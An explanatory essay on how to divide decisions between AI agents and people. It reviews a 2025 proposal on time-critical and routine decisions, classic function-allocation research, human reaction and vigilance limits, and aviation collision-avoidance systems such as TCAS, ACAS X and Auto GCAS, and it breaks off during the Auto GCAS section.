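# Which decisions to hand to AI agents: time-critical, computation-heavy and routine choices with clear metrics

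## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system people should do and which machines should do. Most of its history concerns work that either could do, but no person can make some decisions in time. Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Under hard braking the car needs about 12 metres to stop, so the brakes have to come on within the first 8 metres, which it covers in a little under 0.6 seconds. A driver who takes a second to start braking will hit the child at about 35 km/h.

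In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) propose a way to divide decisions between AI agents and people. Most of the paper concerns the abilities that can emerge when many agents interact, and the proposal takes up one paragraph near the end, in a discussion of open problems. Agents would control local decisions under severe time pressure, such as evasive manoeuvres. They would also handle tasks that need heavy computation, well-defined routine decisions "with clear metrics (and bounded risk)", and decisions that depend on information available only where the agent interacts with its environment. People would keep long-term strategy, novel tasks that call for value judgments, and decisions with significant or irreversible safety risks. An agent that is unsure would refer the decision to a person (escalation). Miehling and colleagues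 offer no experiment to support the proposal and say only that it "may be an effective strategy".

They also worry that their own rule may allow many low-risk automated decisions to add up to a larger risk, and they ask how anyone could reliably detect the build-up. If one decision in 100,000 causes serious harm and an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, serious harm should occur about once every ten days. This estimate assumes that the mistakes are independent. When many copies of one agent share a flaw, the mistakes can happen together, which is worse.

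### Who decides when the instructions run out

Miehling and colleagues frame the division in terms of residual control rights, an idea from the economics of contracts that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s. Suppose a farmer pays a cold store to keep apples at 1 °C until March. In January the power fails, and the store's generator can cool only half the rooms. The contract doesn't cover this, so the store's owner, who controls the generator, chooses whose fruit to save. The authority to make that choice is the residual control right. If the farmer had leased the whole building, including the generator, the farmer would hold that right.

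An instruction to an AI agent is incomplete in the same way. An owner who puts an agent in charge of temperatures and electricity costs will not have told it which customer to let down when it cannot satisfy them all. In contracts, the parties' bargaining power, information, expertise and share of the risk usually settle who holds the right to decide. Miehling and colleagues would settle it mainly by capability, which leaves out who bears the consequences. The owner of the cold store answers to the farmer for a bad choice and may lose money over it, whereas an agent loses nothing. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meaningful human control* that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, nobody can fairly blame a driver for what an automatic brake does in half a second, and the responsibility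 moves to the people who designed and approved the brake.

Most of the decisions the rule gives to agents are not residual. Designers must have foreseen the routine ones to supply clear metrics for them. An agent holds a residual control right only when something unforeseen happens and there is no time to ask. Giving agents that right is the hardest part of the proposal to defend.

Miehling and colleagues say a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes to maintain or improve its performance. A self-driving car qualifies because it models how steering and braking affect its position and speed, and adjusts to road conditions. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, but it doesn't qualify because it has no model of outcomes and its thresholds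 never change. Automation is a wider term that covers any machine carrying out a function a person could perform, including a thermostat.

A thermostat's decisions are frequent, measurable and low in risk, and a machine following a fixed rule handles them very well. Arguing for giving a decision to an AI agent therefore requires showing both that the decision should be taken away from a person and that circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule.

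### Four features and two tests

The proposal depends on four features of a decision, which Miehling and colleagues do not define. The decision deadline is the last moment when an action can still have its intended effect. For the car, it falls just under 0.6 seconds after the child appears. Computational load is the amount of calculation needed to make a good choice. A dispatcher can compare two delivery routes by eye, but not ten thousand.

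A clear metric is a measurable quantity that shows soon after a decision whether it was good. It is easy to confuse with a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in that can improve while the real goal does not. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) put safety first and efficiency second, but suggested judging an air traffic control system by how fully aircraft used the runway. Landings are easy to count, but a controller who tried only to maximize them would bring aircraft in too close together.

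Bounded risk means a known limit on the harm that one wrong decision, or a run of them, can cause. If a purchasing agent has a cap of £100 per order but no cap on the number of orders, only the harm from a single wrong order is limited.

Two rough tests apply these features, and the first is a time budget. Before a person can control a decision, a machine or a person must detect the situation and present it to the decision-maker, who must then understand it, choose and act. Together, these steps must take less time than the deadline allows. In the example below, the numbers are invented and the supervisor watches the car over a video link.

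| Step | Remote supervisor of the car | Manager of the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.1 s | 1 min |
| Present | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| Understand | 1.0 s | 20 min |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 10 min |
| Act | 0.2 s | 60 min |
| Total | 2.1 s | 101 min |
| Decision deadline | 0.6 s | 480 min |

The manager has hours to spare, but the supervisor cannot act in time. The time budget should allow for slow cases rather than the average one, since the manager may be asleep or three alarms may come in at once. An agent can also give people more time to decide, for example by starting the generator immediately and leaving the choice of rooms to the manager.

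The time available for a decision largely determines how a person can be involved. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, which suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. A human on the loop watches and guides a system that acts independently, which suits decisions too fast for approval. A human out of the loop gives at most some initial guidance, which suits systems that cannot communicate regularly with an operator. Even on the loop, a supervisor who needs two seconds to react cannot change a decision a car makes in half a second, though they can stop it from making its next journey.

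The other test compares the expected losses of the person and the machine. Each expected loss is the sum, over all possible errors, of the error's probability times the loss it causes. Suppose the car's sensors give 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are real and 100 are false, and that a collision counts as a loss of 100 units and a needless emergency stop as 2. If drivers collide in 500 of the real cases and ignore every false warning, their loss is 50,000, or 50 per warning. If the machine collides in 45 real cases and brakes for all the false ones, its loss is 4,700, or 4.7 per warning, less than a tenth of the drivers' loss.

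Suppose each warning also carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a software fault that brakes every car of that model at once and does a million units of harm. That adds an expected 100 units per warning, which makes the machine twice as bad as the drivers. A trial of 1,000 warnings would probably not reveal the fault, since it has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Bounded risk therefore has to be a separate condition, because a good average record on a clear metric doesn't show that the risk is bounded.

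### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The 1951 report on air traffic is also the source of the general idea. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited it for the US Air Navigation Development Board, and he and nine other psychologists asked, "What should men do and what should machines do?" Their answer included a list of eleven statements, reprinted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). People seemed better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines seemed better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing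 many things at once.

Speed, computation and routine work are all in the machines' column of Fitts's list, so the 2025 proposal by Miehling and colleagues largely repeats that list. They add conditions about metrics and risk.

The list's claims about where machines do better have only become stronger, but some of its claims about where people do better have weakened. Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines would one day do, and by 2011 de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces. The case for leaving judgment to people is therefore safer if it rests on who should answer for a decision than on people always being better at making it.

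*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers choose a level of automation for each stage, rather than assigning the whole task to a person or a machine. The levels range from no help to a machine that acts without consulting anyone. In between, a machine might recommend one option, or act unless a person objects within a set time. A collision warning automates the first two stages and leaves the driver to decide and brake. In the cold store, a generator that the manager can start remotely automates only the last stage, and it cuts the invented time budget from 101 minutes to little more than 40. A tight deadline is a reason to automate the slow stages, which may or may not include the decision.

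It is less clear whether such levels predict how people behave. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues object to ranking autonomy on any single scale because such a scale ignores context and differences between functions.

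Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, go further and reject the whole exercise. The title plays on a nickname for Fitts's list, "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At". Such lists assume that a machine can take over a person's part in a task without changing the rest. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the work, so people have to adapt their skills and routines, and that designers should ask how people and machines can work together. This objection weakens the expected-loss test. The figure of 50 per warning describes drivers who have always braked for themselves. Drivers who have had an automatic brake for five years may look up less often, which would make their losses higher than earlier measurements suggest when the brake fails to respond.

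De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple, general and roughly true scientific theory because it captures the main regularity of automation, that machines take over what they do better. They argue that theories of cooperation between people and machines are hard to prove wrong and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function. They also note that the 1951 report anticipated much of the criticism. It warned that pilots who lean on the autopilot may lose their manual skill, and it urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it fails. By 1962, Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

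The defence is good but limited, because de Winter and Dodou say that the list, taken as a theory, explains allocations that designers have already made and does not guide new ones. Miehling and colleagues want a rule for future systems. For that purpose, Dekker and Woods's objection still holds, and the sensible response is to measure the person and the machine separately before the change and together after it.

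### Decisions that are both urgent and irreversible

The most serious difficulty with the proposal is that its list of decisions for agents overlaps with its list of decisions for people. Miehling and colleagues give an evasive manoeuvre as an example of a decision for agents, but a swerve at speed can kill someone, and they assign decisions with irreversible safety risks to people. They don't say which list takes priority. As written, their phrase about bounded risk applies only to routine decisions, so the proposal sets no separate limit on the harm an urgent decision may do.

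Specialists in function allocation would mostly prefer that a person decide. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who are on the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed 123 works for the agency in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...*. Nearly all the papers that discussed keeping humans in the loop held that a person alone should decide when the risk is high. But the review left out research on driving, and in one of its own examples the automatic system acts first. When a steam-generator tube ruptures, the reactor will probably shut itself down, and the operator does it only if the automatic shutdown fails. The papers' agreement probably concerns decisions that leave time for judgment.

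When there is no time for a person to decide, reserving the decision for a person does not give them control. The deadline passes and the car carries on towards the child, and hitting the child is irreversible too. It is more useful to ask which mistake can be undone. A needless stop usually does little harm and a missed one can kill, so the case for letting the machine decide is strong. In air defence, firing at the wrong aircraft and failing to fire at an incoming missile can both kill, so the short deadline is a much weaker reason to let the machine decide.

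An agent cannot escalate urgent decisions to a person in time. Miehling and colleagues ask how an agent could hand over a decision early enough for a person to interpret the information and act, which is impossible with 0.6 seconds left. People can still exercise control beforehand by deciding where the system may operate, which actions it may take, how certain it must be before it takes them, and what it should do when it is unsure and nobody has time to answer. Hobbs and Li similarly define an autonomous system as one with "delegated and bounded authority" from a human.

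## Why people are poorly placed to make these decisions

### Speed

A person who is waiting for a light to come on, and has only one key to press when it does, usually presses it about 0.2 seconds later. This simple reaction time is close to the best that anyone can manage with a signal they see. If there are several possible signals, each with its own key, the person also has to choose, which takes longer. William Hick measured how much longer in 1952, and Ray Hyman extended the work a year later. According to the Hick–Hyman law, reaction time (RT) rises in a straight line with the information in the choice (H), which depends on the number of equally likely signals (n):

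H = log₂(n + 1)

RT = a + bH

The 1 stands for the possibility that no signal comes. The constants a and b vary between people and tasks. Suppose a is 0.05 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit, which is roughly right for practised people in a laboratory. With one possible signal, H is 1 and the reaction takes 0.20 seconds. With three, H is 2 and the reaction takes 0.35 seconds, and with seven, H is 3 and it takes 0.50 seconds.

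Choosing among a few familiar responses is therefore quick, but responding to a surprise takes far longer. The law describes people who know every signal and expect one at any moment, and even in the laboratory Hyman found slower responses to rarer signals. Real emergencies can be very rare. *What's going on up there* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), a study of radar data at EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, found that crews received a collision alarm requiring them to change or limit their climb or descent about once in 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get such an alarm roughly every eight years.

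Morast (2026) points out in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* that the crew will want to understand what is happening when a warning comes. They may look out of the window, check other displays or wait for the controller to speak. Morast is promoting a display meant to warn crews earlier, but international standards also allow for this delay by giving the pilot five seconds to respond. That is ten times as long as a choice among seven options takes in the laboratory, and drivers who must take back control from an automated car can need even longer.

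### Calculation

In 1956 George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. In 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Comparing three options on three criteria involves nine values, so most people would need to write them down.

The number of options can also grow very quickly. A van with ten deliveries can make them in 3,628,800 different orders, and a person who checked one order every second without sleeping would need 42 days. People settle for an option that seems good enough, which usually works for ten deliveries. This approach is less reliable when a slightly worse choice has serious consequences, or when the options change faster than anyone can list them.

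People also choose only one response at a time, so when two signals arrive close together, the second has to wait. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes two airliners flying towards each other at about 7,000 feet while their controller was busy with a different conflict. By the time the controller told one of them to descend, they were less than five nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, the collision alarms in both cockpits went off.

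### Repetition

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on submarine patrols missed more contacts as their watch went on. To find out, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. About 24 times an hour the pointer made a double step, and the volunteers had to press a key. Over a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

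Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Mackworth's figures do not support so strong a claim, since his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals in the second hour. But those signals came every two or three minutes, whereas someone supervising a reliable machine may wait months for one.

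*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), by Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani, examines why people get worse at watching for signals over time. By the end of a session, people were more reluctant to report a signal, worse at telling signals from non-signals, and more prone to lapses in which they missed even obvious ones. Better instructions or incentives might correct the reluctance but are less likely to help with the other two problems, so telling a supervisor to pay attention is a weak safeguard.

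### Why supervising a machine brings the limits back

*Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge's 1983 paper, explains why letting a machine act while a person watches it often goes badly. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks include watching for rare faults, which Mackworth's volunteers found hard, and taking over once something has gone wrong, when the operator needs more skill than usual.

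Whoever takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. A supervisor who has to take over in an emergency gets no such preparation and may not have been paying much attention, since there is little reason to watch a dependable machine. In a flight simulation that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported in 1993, volunteers did two tasks by hand while an automatic system looked after the engines. They noticed about four-fifths of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant.

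Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for years may become a beginner again. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation taken away. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The loss may therefore be greater in thinking than in manual control.

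More recent evidence comes from private and other non-airline flying in the United States. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a safety committee's warning that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill can contribute to crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. For example, an autopilot can hide a build-up of ice by holding height and heading. There are about 40 of these crashes in a typical year from all causes, not only automation, and roughly half are fatal. The committee also says that better cockpit technology has made them less common.

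A supervisor who is paying attention may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported a simulator experiment in which airline pilots received a false automated warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. All the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. In interviews, they insisted that they would only have reduced its power. People who approve a software agent's actions one after another can fall into a similar habit.

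In *Ironies of Automation*, a review that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch (2017) found that the problems she described were still unresolved more than three decades later. Strauch had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

### Airliner collision alarms

Large airliners worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), a last resort for when controllers and crews have let two aircraft get too close. The system chooses the manoeuvre and a pilot flies it. Morast reports that in summer 2026 two passenger aircraft came within seconds of colliding over Atlanta before their TCAS units intervened.

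*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how TCAS works. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay in the reply gives the distance. The software then projects both flight paths forward in a straight line and estimates the time left until the aircraft are closest. For two aircraft flying straight at each other, this is the distance divided by the closing speed, so airliners 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds.

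TCAS first alerts the crew 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, so that they can look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it orders a manoeuvre 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The software simulates a climb and a descent and selects whichever gives more vertical separation. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation, which is 400 feet in an example by Kuchar and Drumm. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

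The simulated pilot waits 5 seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If the order comes 25 seconds before two level aircraft would collide, and only one of them manoeuvres, a pilot who waits 5 seconds gains about 460 feet of separation. A pilot who waits 10 seconds gains about 335 feet, because each extra second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet.

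TCAS follows a large set of fixed rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table of actions computed beforehand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how to produce the table from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of decisions under uncertainty. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the penalty for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

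In ACAS X, a state includes the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and the actions are the possible orders, including no order. A near-collision has a very large cost and an order has a small one. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards, finding the cheapest action in every state:

V(s) = minimum over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, and c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a. The sum is the average cost of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities.

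In an invented example, a near-collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an order has a penalty of 10. One step before the aircraft pass, the chance of a near-collision is 2% with no order and 0.5% with an order to climb. The expected penalty is 200 with no order and 10 + 50 = 60 with the order, so the table's entry is "climb". If the chances were 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties would be 5 and 11, so the entry would be "no order". The lower expected penalty becomes V for that state, and the computer uses it to work out the best action one step earlier.

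A realistic model of aircraft collision avoidance may need 10 million states, with more possible flight paths through them than there are particles in the universe. A desktop computer can solve it in about ten minutes by working backwards, which avoids listing the paths. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and looks up the answer. Some of the answers surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, for instance, it can be best to wait a moment and see which ends up higher.

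In simulations, ACAS X cut the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. It did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it gave 38% more orders, because Kochenderfer and colleagues hadn't included those approaches in the model they used to optimise it.

ACAS X represents the outcomes of its actions, which TCAS does only crudely, but it does not revise its table in flight. Neither system fully meets the definition of functional agency that Miehling and colleagues use, because neither adapts when the relation between actions and outcomes changes. The good record of collision alarms is therefore evidence for handing the choice of manoeuvre to a machine, but little evidence for handing it to an adaptive agent.

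### How often pilots follow the order

Both systems depend on the pilot, who may refuse an order if following it would endanger the aircraft. Researchers have used radar recordings to check whether pilots follow the orders. Kuchar and Drumm looked at orders to climb in the Boston area. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, examined first orders to climb or descend around large US airports. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined first orders of all kinds in the busiest part of European airspace and scored the same data in two ways.

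| Study | Orders | What counted as following | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuchar and Drumm | Climb orders, 2005–06 | Starting within 5 s and reaching 1,500 ft/min | 13% |
| Londner and Moss | 80,955 climb or descend orders, 2008–16 | At least 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 s | 56% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, strict method | 1,176 orders | Required vertical speed after 8 s | 38% |
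| Michalski and Drozdowski, lenient method | The same 1,176 orders | As above, allowing for reaction time and gradual acceleration | 55% |

The definitions explain much of the variation. Suppose a pilot climbing at 2,500 feet per minute is ordered to level off, waits the permitted 5 seconds and then slows the climb at the expected rate. Eight seconds after the order, the aircraft is still climbing at about 1,050 feet per minute. The strict method counts this as flying in the opposite direction, although the pilot responded correctly. For the Airbus A320 family, the strict method counted 84 opposite responses to 196 level-off orders, and the lenient method counted none. The lenient method is probably fairer, but even by that method pilots fully followed little more than half of these orders. By either method, they never fully followed more than a third of orders to climb or descend. Many of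 the remaining pilots went the right way too slowly.

In Boston, 24% of pilots moved in the opposite direction to a climb order. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes an Airbus A319 pilot who was climbing when the collision-avoidance system TCAS gave the order "adjust vertical speed". The pilot was supposed to climb more slowly, but climbed much faster and nearly hit another aircraft. A later version of TCAS says "level off" instead.

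However, not following an order is often harmless. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US orders came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet. In these nuisance activations, the system works as designed but gives an order that the situation doesn't call for. Pilots can often see the other aircraft and know it is no threat. They complied with only 29% of orders to reverse a climb or descent, and many of those cases were approaches to parallel runways.

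Low compliance would not matter much if pilots ignored only the needless orders. Londner and Moss tested whether they do by simulating almost four million dangerous encounters. In one version, every pilot ordered to climb or descend had the same average chance of complying. In the other, the chance depended on the circumstances, as it does in the radar data. The second version produced more near-collisions, because pilots tended to comply less in the encounters where complying would have helped most. The model did not cover parallel approaches, and it assumed that habits from mostly safe encounters carry over to dangerous ones, but the result is still a good reason to doubt that pilots reliably know which orders they can ignore.

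Collision avoidance systems also need to account for variation in how pilots respond. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer) warns that a system optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way becomes less safe when real pilots don't. The paper's version includes a range of possible responses, and ACAS X does the same by giving some probability to many different delays.

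### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller was working two positions and noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then told the Russian crew to climb faster and the DHL crew to descend faster. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

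TCAS can reverse its orders during an encounter. A reversal would probably have prevented the collision, since the Russian crew were already descending and the DHL crew were following its orders. According to Kuchar and Drumm, no reversal came because the unit on the Russian aircraft had priority, and it predicted the aircraft's path as if the crew were obeying the order to climb. The predicted separation looked adequate until the last few seconds. Even if the DHL unit had had priority, there would probably have been no reversal, because the software did not allow one while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in height.

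Researchers monitoring European airspace found ten cases, including Überlingen, in which one crew flew opposite to a TCAS order, TCAS issued no reversal, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. EUROCONTROL estimated that this happened more than 50 times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about once every four years. To solve the problem, TCAS version 7.1 checks whether the aircraft is moving as ordered and drops the 100-foot rule.

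The people involved also lacked a clear rule about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. German investigators found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now tells pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to inform the controller if it takes them off their clearance. This makes sense because TCAS updates every second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old and the controller may not know that TCAS has given an order. The controller in EUROCONTROL's 2002 bulletin also gave an instruction opposite to the alarm's.

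Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 airliners to fly TCAS orders automatically, partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist*. The crew supervise the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot. In models tested by SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, automatic responses within 4 seconds significantly improved safety, whatever proportion of pilots the researchers assumed would comply. This strongly supports automating the manoeuvre as well as the decision. But an autopilot also follows needless orders, so the case for automation is stronger when the system gives fewer of them.

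### What people still do better

A crew can have information that TCAS lacks. Kuchar and Drumm list dangerous weather, terrain, aircraft without transponders and controllers' instructions, and say these gaps are a major reason why regulators certified TCAS only to advise. Pilots landing on parallel runways in clear weather can see the neighbouring aircraft and have often accepted responsibility for staying clear of it. In Londner and Moss's data, 92% of the orders that pilots ignored on these approaches were orders to climb, which would normally have meant abandoning the landing. A pilot who ignores such an order is weighing a small collision risk against the disruption of another approach, and TCAS has no information about that disruption.

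Pilots can't spot other aircraft reliably enough to do without an alarm. Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed a total of 226 people, and the US Congress required TCAS, an onboard collision-warning system, partly because of the limits of visual lookout.

People have a clearer advantage when something happens that the designers did not plan for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. In January 2009, for example, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 soon after take-off from New York. The checklist for losing both engines assumed that the aircraft would be at high altitude, and the crew had time for only part of it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had to weigh the chance of saving the aircraft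 by landing on a runway against the danger of crashing in a crowded city. He landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Under the proposal by Miehling and colleagues, a person would make a decision like that because it is novel and calls for a value judgment. The crew had 208 seconds between the bird strike and the landing, at least six times as long as a pilot has after a TCAS order, but the time they spent thinking still reduced their chance of reaching a runway. When investigators later had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator, several who immediately turned back reached a runway. In the one attempt that added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the aircraft crashed.

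## Fighter aircraft that take over from the pilot

Captain Sullenberger was conscious throughout the 208 seconds he had, but a fighter pilot in a very tight turn can pass out because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. An unconscious pilot can't hear an alarm like TCAS. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, cite research that puts the total incapacitation at 28 seconds. The aircraft may hit the ground sooner than that. Fighter Sweep, a military pilots' website, describes a student's F-16 that could have dropped from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds.

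The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system, which entered service on F-16s in 2014.

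Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the system was fully functional in the early 1990s, long before the Air Force adopted it, but that the programme stopped because of what accident data seemed to show. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed those data and found that the earlier study had left out flight hours, so it gave no accident rates. When he added the hours, he saw that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

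### How the recovery works

While the pilot flies, the software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began immediately. It calculates this path from the aircraft's position, speed and performance, then compares it with a stored terrain map. It adds a safety margin above the ground to allow for map errors and the delay before the aircraft responds. FAA VAIL Project's *gcas details* puts this margin at only a couple of hundred feet.

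The system waits as long as the predicted path stays above the buffer. When the path is about to dip into it, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the software checks itself for errors, rolls the F-16 upright and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows when the recovery has to start. The height lost in the pull-up is

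h = v²(1 − cos γ) / a

where v is the speed, γ is the angle of the dive and a is the acceleration that bends the path upwards. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 820 feet per second, or about 485 knots. It loses 580 feet of height every second, so if rolling upright takes one second, the roll costs 580 feet. Gravity uses up about 1g of the 5g pull, which leaves 4g to curve the path, and the pull-up costs about 1,530 feet. With a buffer of 200 feet, the recovery must begin about 2,310 feet above the ground, four seconds before impact.

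Pilots can intervene, although descriptions of how differ. NASA says the system locks the pilot's controls during the recovery. The lock can't be complete, because Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions an override and describes a student who regained consciousness during a recovery and pulled harder than the system did.

Auto GCAS represents the outcomes of its actions in more detail than TCAS, but it follows fixed rules and does not learn from experience. It is automation rather than an AI agent under the definition Miehling and colleagues use.

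### Why it waits until the last moment

A warning would have to come much earlier than an automatic recovery. If the pilot in the example took the five seconds that TCAS allows for a response, the aircraft would lose another 2,900 feet, so the warning would have to sound at about 5,200 feet. Fighter pilots practise attacks by diving towards the ground, and many who passed through 5,200 feet would be doing so on purpose. Because an automatic recovery is faster, it can prevent a crash even if it waits until very few pilots would still be diving on purpose, which helps it avoid false alarms.

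How hard the aircraft pulls up matters for the same reason. At 2g, the recovery in the example would have to begin almost 7,000 feet up. Altunkaya and Özkol report a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery must be "timely and aggressive". In their mathematical version, the aircraft uses the maximum permitted control input and comes exactly as close to the ground as the buffer allows. Pilots tend to see an earlier or gentler recovery as unnecessary, because they could have waited and pulled harder themselves.

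*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines how to bring Auto GCAS to light aircraft. According to the study, Air Force test crews classify dives by the time left to notice an error and recover. More than eight seconds is routine, less than four is medium risk and less than 2.5 is high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the crews require a well-tested automatic recovery system. Nobody has validated these thresholds statistically, and they apply to alert professionals. For a disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for Auto GCAS to act with four to ten seconds left.

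Light aircraft can't copy the F-16's recovery because their autopilots generally pull less than 2g. Test flights for the FAA study suggested that a gentler recovery can still work without many false alarms if the software compares several escape paths.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three rules, in order of priority: "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Shapiro describes the first as a ban on making the aircraft uncontrollable, exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or putting either in danger. The second means that pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation without the system intervening.

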